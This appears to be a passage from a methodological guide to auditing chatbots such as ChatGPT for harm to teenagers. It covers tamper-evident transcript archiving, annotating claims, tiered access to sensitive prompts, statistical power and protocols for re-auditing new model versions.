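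But once a JSON file is on her computer, the auditor can edit it as easily as any other text. Exports also leave out chats she has already deleted. If she uses an account only for the audit, the export should contain as many conversations as there are runs in her log, and any shortfall needs an explanation.

A *cryptographic hash* can show that a file hasn't changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that gives the original string. If the auditor gives the hash to a repository on the day of the test, anyone can later confirm that the transcript is the file she had that day. If she keeps both the file and the hash to herself, the hash proves almost nothing, because she can replace both. Even a hash held by a repository can't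 show that the transcript was genuine, because she could have hashed a forged one.

She can also link the hashes so that nobody can quietly remove a run:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the full record of run $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so deleting run 17 changes every later hash. If the auditor publishes the final hash on the evening she finishes testing, she can't drop an inconvenient run later without anyone noticing, though she could still have left it out of the log from the start.

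The company can check whether a transcript is genuine better than any of these methods can, because it has its own logs. Microsoft, for instance, confirmed that Bing's leaked system prompt was genuine. But a company may not dispute the words. OpenAI's reported objections to CCDH's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 concerned the API and the date of the test, so an auditor should document the settings as carefully as the replies.

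### A log that hashes every call

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from July 2026 that does much of this record-keeping automatically. The tool uses language models to draft hazard analyses of machines such as automatic brakes and infusion pumps. For each run, it writes a manifest with the software version, model, temperature, seed and exact command, along with hashes of the two main input files. A separate log records each model call on one line, with the time, token count, any error, and SHA-256 hashes of the prompt and response.

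Tetteh and colleagues rely on the log because providers don't guarantee that a rerun will give identical text. They describe the log as proof of what the tool sent and received, but that is a little too strong. Whoever runs the software can rewrite the log, so the proof depends on an outsider having received a copy early.

By default, the tool stores only hashes of the conversations, to limit how much sensitive data it keeps. A case auditor should switch on the option to save the full text, because nobody can turn a hash back into a conversation and the model is unlikely to produce the same conversation again.

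### Linking each claim to a passage

Even with complete and genuine transcripts, readers may not be able to tell which lines led the auditor to her conclusion. Political scientists who work with interviews and old documents address this problem with Annotation for Transparent Inquiry (ATI). An author attaches notes to particular passages of an article, as Karcher and Weber (2019) explain in *Annotation for transparent inquiry*. A note can contain an excerpt from the source (typically 100 to 150 words), an explanation of how it supports the claim, and a link to the full source in a repository. Cambridge University Press offers to display such notes beside the article (*Annotation for Transparent Inquiry (ATI)*).

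Suppose an auditor writes that a chatbot discouraged a teenager from talking to her parents. The auditor's note could quote turns 9 to 11 of run 23, explain why the auditor read "this can stay between us" as discouragement, and record that the second reader took it as a promise of privacy. The note could also link to the whole conversation. Anyone who disagrees with the finding could then argue about those three turns.

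ATI projects also include a statement of which claims the author chose to annotate and why. An auditor needs to write one too, because notes usually cite evidence that supports a claim. When she claims to have found a pattern across conversations, she should also annotate the conversations that don't fit it.

At two workshops in 2018, authors reported that annotating an article with this method took about as much time and energy as writing it. Those who annotated finished articles had to track down notes and sources from months or years before. Reviewers liked the notes, although some wondered why such important details weren't in the main text. An auditor with little time could annotate only her main findings and the verdicts on which her readers disagreed, and write each note as she codes.

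### Reasons not to publish everything

A complete public archive could do harm. Transcripts from an audit of extreme dieting may contain the instructions that the auditor thinks a teenager shouldn't get. She can cut the dangerous details from the public copy, mark how many words she removed, and leave the user's messages and the rest of the reply in place. Readers can still see whether the chatbot refused, warned or complied. OHCHR also recommends labelling disturbing material so that nobody sees it unprepared, which would help the people who code the replies.

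Privacy matters when an audit uses chats from real users rather than invented personas. The 18 people whose chats Moore and colleagues replayed had reported psychological harm, and conversations like theirs can mention partners, colleagues and doctors who never agreed to take part. Removing names is rarely enough to hide people's identities when a conversation runs to hundreds of pages. Replaying a chat also sends it to every company whose model is being tested, so the auditor should ask the user's permission to replay it as well as to publish it.

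*Terms of service* are a smaller obstacle. OHCHR notes that using an invented identity can breach a platform's terms, and that the usual penalty is losing the account. An auditor who poses as a 13-year-old could therefore lose every conversation she hasn't saved. She needs to save her own copy after each session, because OpenAI warns that an export can take up to seven days to arrive. OHCHR objects more strongly to using a false identity to get information from a person, but that objection hardly applies to software unless the product passes a distressed user's conversation to human staff.

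A company may patch its chatbot's replies to the published prompts, or train on them, without fixing the underlying fault. Leaving the prompts out of the report only partly prevents this, because the company already received them during the audit. If the product has a setting to keep chats from being used for training, the auditor can turn it on, but she has to trust that it works.

### Three levels of access

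An auditor can deal with most of these conflicts by giving different people access to different parts of the archive:

| Level | Contents | Who may see it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Report, codebook, settings, a log with one line per run, and transcripts of persona conversations without dangerous details | Anyone | The counts, the coding rules and many of the interpretations |
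| Controlled | Complete transcripts, recordings, exports and each reader's codes | People who apply to a repository and accept its conditions | The coding, the authenticity and the choice of excerpts |
| Withheld | Prompts that reliably obtain dangerous instructions, and some wordings kept for later audits | One or two independent reviewers | Whether the prompts match their public description |

Real users' conversations belong in the controlled level unless the users have agreed to more.

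Withholding material can prevent others from checking an audit. If the auditor decides who may see it, she can admit friendly colleagues and refuse the company or a sceptical journalist, who may be the most likely to find a mistake. A repository should therefore handle requests under published rules and report how many it refuses. The auditor can also set a date for reviewing what she has withheld. The chatbot's retirement is a natural choice, though a prompt that worked on the old model may still work on its successor.

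An auditor who withholds a prompt can publish its hash, so that years later she can show she hasn't replaced the prompt with a better one. If the prompt is short, an outsider could discover it by hashing thousands of likely wordings until one matched. To prevent this, the auditor can add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and keep the string secret too.

The public still has to trust a reviewer about anything that depends on withheld prompts, so an auditor shouldn't base her main finding on them if milder prompts show the same fault. If she claims only that a chatbot can behave a certain way, a transcript with the dangerous details removed is much more convincing than one that nobody may read.

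### A comparison model that won't be withdrawn

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the auditor runs her scenarios on both the product and an open-weight model, and archives that model, a later team can repeat at least the open-weight part of the audit.

Repeating an audit on a stored open model mainly helps to check the later team's method. Suppose that the model fails in 18 of 60 conversations in 2026, and that a new team repeats the audit in 2028 and counts 35 failures. Since the model hasn't changed, the new testers are probably more persistent or the new readers stricter. The team should find out which before drawing conclusions about the product. A count of 17 would be reassuring, but with 60 conversations in each audit, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

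The auditor needs to archive the exact model weights, including any compression, together with the software used to run them and its settings. The model's name is not enough, because Gao and colleagues found that some services run altered versions of open models, and Li and colleagues got very different scores from one model in three software packages. The auditor should also choose a model small enough for a later team to run on hardware it can afford.

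Testing an open model can't confirm a finding about the product. The model is trained differently and lacks the product's filters, memory and age settings, so it may be safe where the product fails, or the reverse. If both fail the same way, the problem may be widespread, but the transcripts remain the only direct evidence about the product.

Auditors can archive nearly everything when the model they are auditing is open. Gautam and colleagues released the code, exact settings, scenarios and raw outputs behind SimpleAudit, and most of their tests used models that ran on local computers. However, their strongest auditor and judge was GPT-5. Once OpenAI shuts GPT-5 off, other teams will be able to rerun the local tests but will have to rely on the saved outputs for the rest.

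## How should an audit be repeated on a later version?

An audit describes a chatbot at the time of the test. Companies release new versions every few months, so the findings may no longer hold. An auditor can send the same prompts to the new version, but if the results differ, the version change is only one possible cause.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

In 2026, Common Sense Media had an unusually good chance to compare two versions of ChatGPT. On 13 July it began testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers, and it was still testing when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and features for users whom OpenAI knows or suspects to be 13 to 17, rather than a separate app. Parents who link their own account can get alerts about dangerous conversations.

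Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. From 25 August to 28 September, the testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of account both times.

The clearest comparison comes from 390 mental health prompts that the testers sent from 13-year-olds' accounts that were linked to a parent. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource.

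| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The replies improved in some ways after the launch. They were about half as long, and the clinical reviewers thought some of the advice was better than in July. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay both before and after the launch. But the later replies were harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one. Nearly all the earlier replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13 percent of the later ones did. Replies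 to 168 prompts about things like friendship hardly changed, even though OpenAI had promised that the chatbot would not imply that it had feelings.

News reports most often repeated the finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, based on the 26 percent of replies without any crisis resource. Before the launch, the figure was 23 percent. The difference is about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance, so the result is evidence that the new version often fails, but not that it is worse than the old one. ChatGPT fell short of Common Sense Media's 95 percent threshold both times.

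The overall drop in the share of replies that named a hotline is slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 9 points if the replies are independent. The change varied widely by topic. For depression, the share fell from 63 to 3 percent, which fits a drop from 19 of 30 replies to 1 of 30. For substance use, it rose from 4 to 58 percent.

Changes this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the replies were independent. However, they may not have been independent, because at least some of the prompts formed sequences in which the teenager's condition got worse. If all 30 prompts on a topic belonged to one conversation, the testers compared one conversation before the launch with one after it. Repeating each sequence several times in both periods would have shown how much the replies normally vary.

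### What else changed that summer

Common Sense Media acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of the teen mode from a change in the underlying model. OpenAI did update GPT-5.6 that August. Fowler (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that on several measures ChatGPT "performed worse after Teen mode arrived". The timing is accurate, but many readers will take this to mean that the teen mode caused the decline.

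The product also changed during the second round of tests. Alerts about eating disorders didn't start until 10 September, so only an alert missing after that date could be a failure of the alert system. During one conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT showed the tester two replies to choose between, with a note that the choice was feedback on a new version. At least one test account may therefore have been part of an A/B test.

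The accounts differed too. One linked account had received 990 prompts before the launch, while its counterpart after the launch received 450. Memory was on, so earlier conversations could have affected later replies in both cases. Common Sense Media didn't measure agreement between its readers, so a stricter reader in September could have made the chatbot look worse. Strictness matters little when checking whether a reply names a hotline, but it could matter when judging whether a reply sounds like a friend.

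### What a control account would add

A control account is one that the change under study doesn't affect. The auditor sends it the same prompts on the same days as the other accounts, before and after the change. She can then estimate the effect of the change as

$$(T_2-T_1)-(C_2-C_1)$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the results on the teenage accounts before and after the launch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the results on the control accounts. Suppose hotlines had also become 7 points less common on the control accounts. The teen mode would then explain only 3 of the 10 points, and the rest would probably come from a change that affected everyone.

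The best controls were teenage accounts that didn't have the teen mode yet, which were available only briefly while OpenAI was gradually introducing it. Common Sense Media checked that its accounts had the new mode, but it could also have tested a few that didn't have it yet.

Adult accounts would have been the next best control, although a model update might affect adults and teenagers differently. OpenAI also says that it adds some content protections while it works out a user's age, and these can also affect an adult account on which the tester writes like a 13-year-old. A control also makes the estimate less precise, because it adds two more uncertain numbers. With 201 independent replies in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 12 points instead of 9.

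If the provider still serves the old snapshot through its API, the auditor can avoid most of these problems by running both versions on the same days. That comparison covers only the models, though, and the teen mode consists mostly of the layers around the model.

### The alerts that never came

In a separate test, Common Sense Media tried to find out what triggers a parental alert. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and played one of four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

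The main test ran for weeks and produced four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on the severity of what a teenager says.

After reading a draft, OpenAI told Common Sense Media that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help pages. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI thinks "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

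The exact number of accounts matters, and "several" doesn't give it. If 12 accounts had working links and none produced an alert, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that such conversations trigger an alert less than 22 percent of the time. With only five such accounts, the limit is 45 percent. Parents would probably find either rate too low for a feature meant to warn them of an emergency.

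The explanation based on account history is less certain. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of earlier crisis conversations, but they had probably also been linked for weeks. A tester could separate the two effects by holding the same conversation on four groups of accounts, with old or new links and with or without earlier crisis conversations. One group would have old links and only homework conversations in its history. Common Sense Media warns that a teenager with such an account may be no better protected than one with a new account, which is plausible but so far only an inference.

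OpenAI also disputes other findings. In one test, testers wrote like young teenagers on adult accounts for a week, and the accounts never switched to the teen mode. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its age estimate can take up to two weeks. A retest therefore has to run for longer than the slowest feature takes to start working.

OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both this increase and the drop from 33 to 23 percent could be true. The total could rise because more teenagers talked about a crisis, or because they asked more often about drugs, the topic on which Common Sense Media saw many more hotlines. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing, for each topic and week, the share of relevant conversations in which a hotline appeared.

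OpenAI is also one of Common Sense Media's funders, as ABC News notes. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute behind it receives funding from makers of some of the products it tests, and says these companies have no control over the results.

### Retests by other groups

When CCDH tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent a new set of 120 prompts to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 53 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 43 percent. *Fake Friend*, CCDH's earlier audit of GPT-4o, had found 53 percent harmful replies with different prompts, so comparing GPT-5 with that result would have made the two models look equally bad. Rates from different sets of prompts are also easy to confuse. A slide by Kaun (2026) about CCDH's work, for example, gives 43 percent as the result of *Fake Friend*.

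When both models get the same prompts, the auditor can also compare their verdicts prompt by prompt, which is a better test than comparing the totals of 63 and 52 harmful replies. The test counts only the prompts on which the verdicts differ. If GPT-5 did worse on 11 prompts and better on none, chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 1,000 tries. If it did worse on 40 and better on 29, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23 percent of the time. Both cases give the same totals, so an audit should publish the verdict on each prompt.

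CCDH's other main finding doesn't need such care. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation 99 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 9 percent. CCDH considered these invitations dangerous, whereas Common Sense Media considered it dangerous when ChatGPT stopped asking questions in its replies. The two views are compatible, because offering to write another diet plan is very different from asking whether someone feels faint. An auditor who only counted question marks in both versions would have missed that difference.

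OpenAI objected mainly that CCDH had used the API for this comparison. CCDH had also tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT itself. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to hold two conversations on 16 September 2025, then reported the 20 most harmful replies to OpenAI. These conversations are evidence that ChatGPT itself can give harmful replies, but not of how often it does.

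The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, have run two rounds of tests on how chatbots answer questions about the news. In the first round, BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of replies. In the second, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries found significant problems in 45 percent. Most of the second group hadn't taken part in the first round, so the BBC and EBU don't treat the difference as a fall of 6 points. They compared the BBC's results separately and found that the rate fell from 51 to 37 percent.

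Even that comparison isn't exact. The second round had a new set of 30 core questions and used the free versions of the chatbots. The organisers had to change the questions because news goes out of date, but the choice of questions affects the score. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of replies about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems, compared with 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A round with more questions like the World Cup one would look like an improvement. In future rounds, which the EBU hopes to run on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), the organisers could reuse some questions with stable answers and report those results separately.

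Testing several companies' products each time also helps auditors distinguish a change in the models from a change in the grading. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* repeated a test of whether models will argue for extreme positions, and found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had got worse. If the grader had simply become stricter, all three would probably have looked worse.

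### How large a difference is large enough?

Suppose an auditor runs a prompt 20 times in March and gets 11 harmful replies. In September she runs it 20 times on the new version and gets 5. The rate has fallen from 55 to 25 percent, so the chatbot seems much safer.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a difference this large. If the version made no difference, the 16 harmful replies would be scattered at random among the 40 runs, and one of the two groups of 20 would contain 11 or more of them about 11 percent of the time. That is a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An interval based on Wilson's method puts the true fall between roughly zero and 54 percentage points. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the problem has become rarer.

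To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 55 to 25 percent, she needs about 41 runs of each version by the standard formula, which is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. Fisher's test is more conservative and requires about 48 runs of each version. Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect, about 173 of each version for a fall from 55 to 40 percent.

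If the old version is gone, the auditor can't add to its 20 runs. Running the new version thousands of times would establish its rate almost exactly, but even then she would detect a fall from 55 to 25 percent only about three-quarters of the time. The number of runs in the first audit limits every later comparison, so it is worth doing more runs than the first report needs.

These calculations apply to repeated runs of one prompt. When an audit uses a family of prompts, the auditor should compare the versions prompt by prompt, as in the CCDH example, because differences between the prompts can otherwise hide a change between versions.

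### Why a finding may not come back

When a failure doesn't recur, it is tempting to conclude that the company has fixed it or that the first auditor was wrong. There are at least six possible reasons:

- Chance may have produced more failures the first time or fewer the second time.
- The company may have repaired the fault.
- The company may have changed only the replies to the published prompts.
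- The second auditor may have used a different kind of account or reached the chatbot by a different route.
- The second audit's readers may have applied a different standard.
- The first auditor may have made a mistake.

An apparent improvement is especially likely to be due to chance if the auditor published the prompts that failed most often. Suppose an auditor runs 50 prompts five times each, and every prompt has a 20 percent chance of failing on each run. About three of the prompts will fail at least three times by chance. If she publishes those three and tests them again, they will fail about one time in five, and an unchanged chatbot will seem to have improved.

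She can avoid this by dividing her prompts in half at random before she sees any results. She runs them all, publishes one half and withholds the other. Because the split is random, the system should fail about equally often on both halves at first, and should continue to if it changes in a general way. When she repeats the audit, she adds fresh paraphrases of the published requests.

In this invented example, the numbers are harmful replies per 100 runs, before and after an update. The paraphrases are new, so they have only one number.

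| Published prompts | Fresh paraphrases | Withheld prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, then 5 | 50 | 52, then 50 | The company patched the exact published wordings |
| 55, then 5 | 7 | 52, then 49 | It fixed those particular requests, but not similar ones |
| 55, then 5 | 7 | 52, then 6 | The fault is mostly gone, or the account, route or readers changed |
| 55, then 48 | 50 | 52, then 47 | Any change is small enough to be chance |

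Engineers may add a published failure to their own tests and stop working on it once those tests pass, without meaning to fool auditors. Since the company received even the withheld prompts during the first audit, the auditor can also write a few new ones that she has never sent. These have no earlier results for comparison, but if the chatbot fails on them, the fault is still there.

If results improve on all three sets of prompts, the auditor can't tell from those results whether the company repaired the fault or the audit itself changed. Switching from the API to the app can be enough to explain an improvement. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found ChatGPT's app safer than its API, so an auditor who used the API in March and the app in September could report progress even if neither had changed.

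Routing inside the product is harder to control, because ChatGPT can switch models in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that it routes sensitive messages "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The auditor can make different routing less likely by sending the same messages from accounts with the same age, plan and memory settings.

The auditor can check for a change in standards by having the new readers recode some of the old transcripts. The old files may also reveal a mistake, such as a wrongly recorded setting or a persona that was less clearly a child than the report suggested.

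If none of these explains the difference, it becomes more likely that the company fixed the problem, especially if it has described a fix. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025 that, by OpenAI's own standards, reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. After such an improvement, a chatbot that had failed 55 percent of the time would still fail 11 to 19 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore expect two to four failures in 20 runs, which wouldn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

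### What happens to the old transcript

CCDH held its ChatGPT conversations 17 days before that update. If someone repeated them in November and got only safe replies, CCDH's transcripts would still be accurate records of what ChatGPT wrote on 16 September, because the second test would have examined a different system. Only evidence about the original conversations, such as signs of forgery, could refute the transcripts.

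If a later version passes a retest, "ChatGPT gave a 13-year-old's account harmful advice in September 2025" remains true, but "ChatGPT gives 13-year-olds harmful advice" needs recent evidence. A company can fairly ask an auditor to add the date of the successful retest to the old report, but the newer version's better behavior doesn't make the original finding false.

If the new version fails in the same way, the old transcript is more believable, but it could still have been edited. The fault could also have disappeared for several months and then come back, so an auditor who has tested only twice can't say that it was there all along.

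### A protocol for repeating an audit

1. During the first audit, divide the prompts at random into a published half and a withheld half. Run both halves, and save every transcript, setting and code.
2. Before the second audit, decide what size of change would matter and calculate how many runs it takes to detect. For a fall from 55 to 25 percent, plan at least 41 runs of each version. If the first audit had fewer, say so in advance and expect an uncertain answer.
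3. Write down the questions, the measures and the rule for calling something better or worse. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* published its questions before the tests began, but an auditor should also publish the rule.
4. Ask the company what it has changed and how long each safety feature takes to start working on a new account. Record the answer, and wait at least that long.
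5. Match the accounts from the first audit in age, plan, country, memory and earlier use. Add control accounts that the change doesn't affect, or run the old snapshot on the same days if it is still available.
6. Run a reference set before, during and after the test, so that a silent update doesn't go unnoticed.
7. Send the published prompts, fresh paraphrases and withheld prompts in random order, each in a fresh chat. For long conversations, keep the same decision rules and repeat the whole conversation.
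8. Mix the old and new replies, remove dates and version names, and have the same readers code them all with the same codebook.
9. Compare the versions prompt by prompt. Report each set of prompts separately, with the number of runs and the margin of error, and include the results that didn't change.
10. If a failure has disappeared, check the account, the route, the readers and the original files before calling it fixed. Then test again a few weeks later.
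11. Add the new result and its date to the original report, and leave the old transcripts in place.
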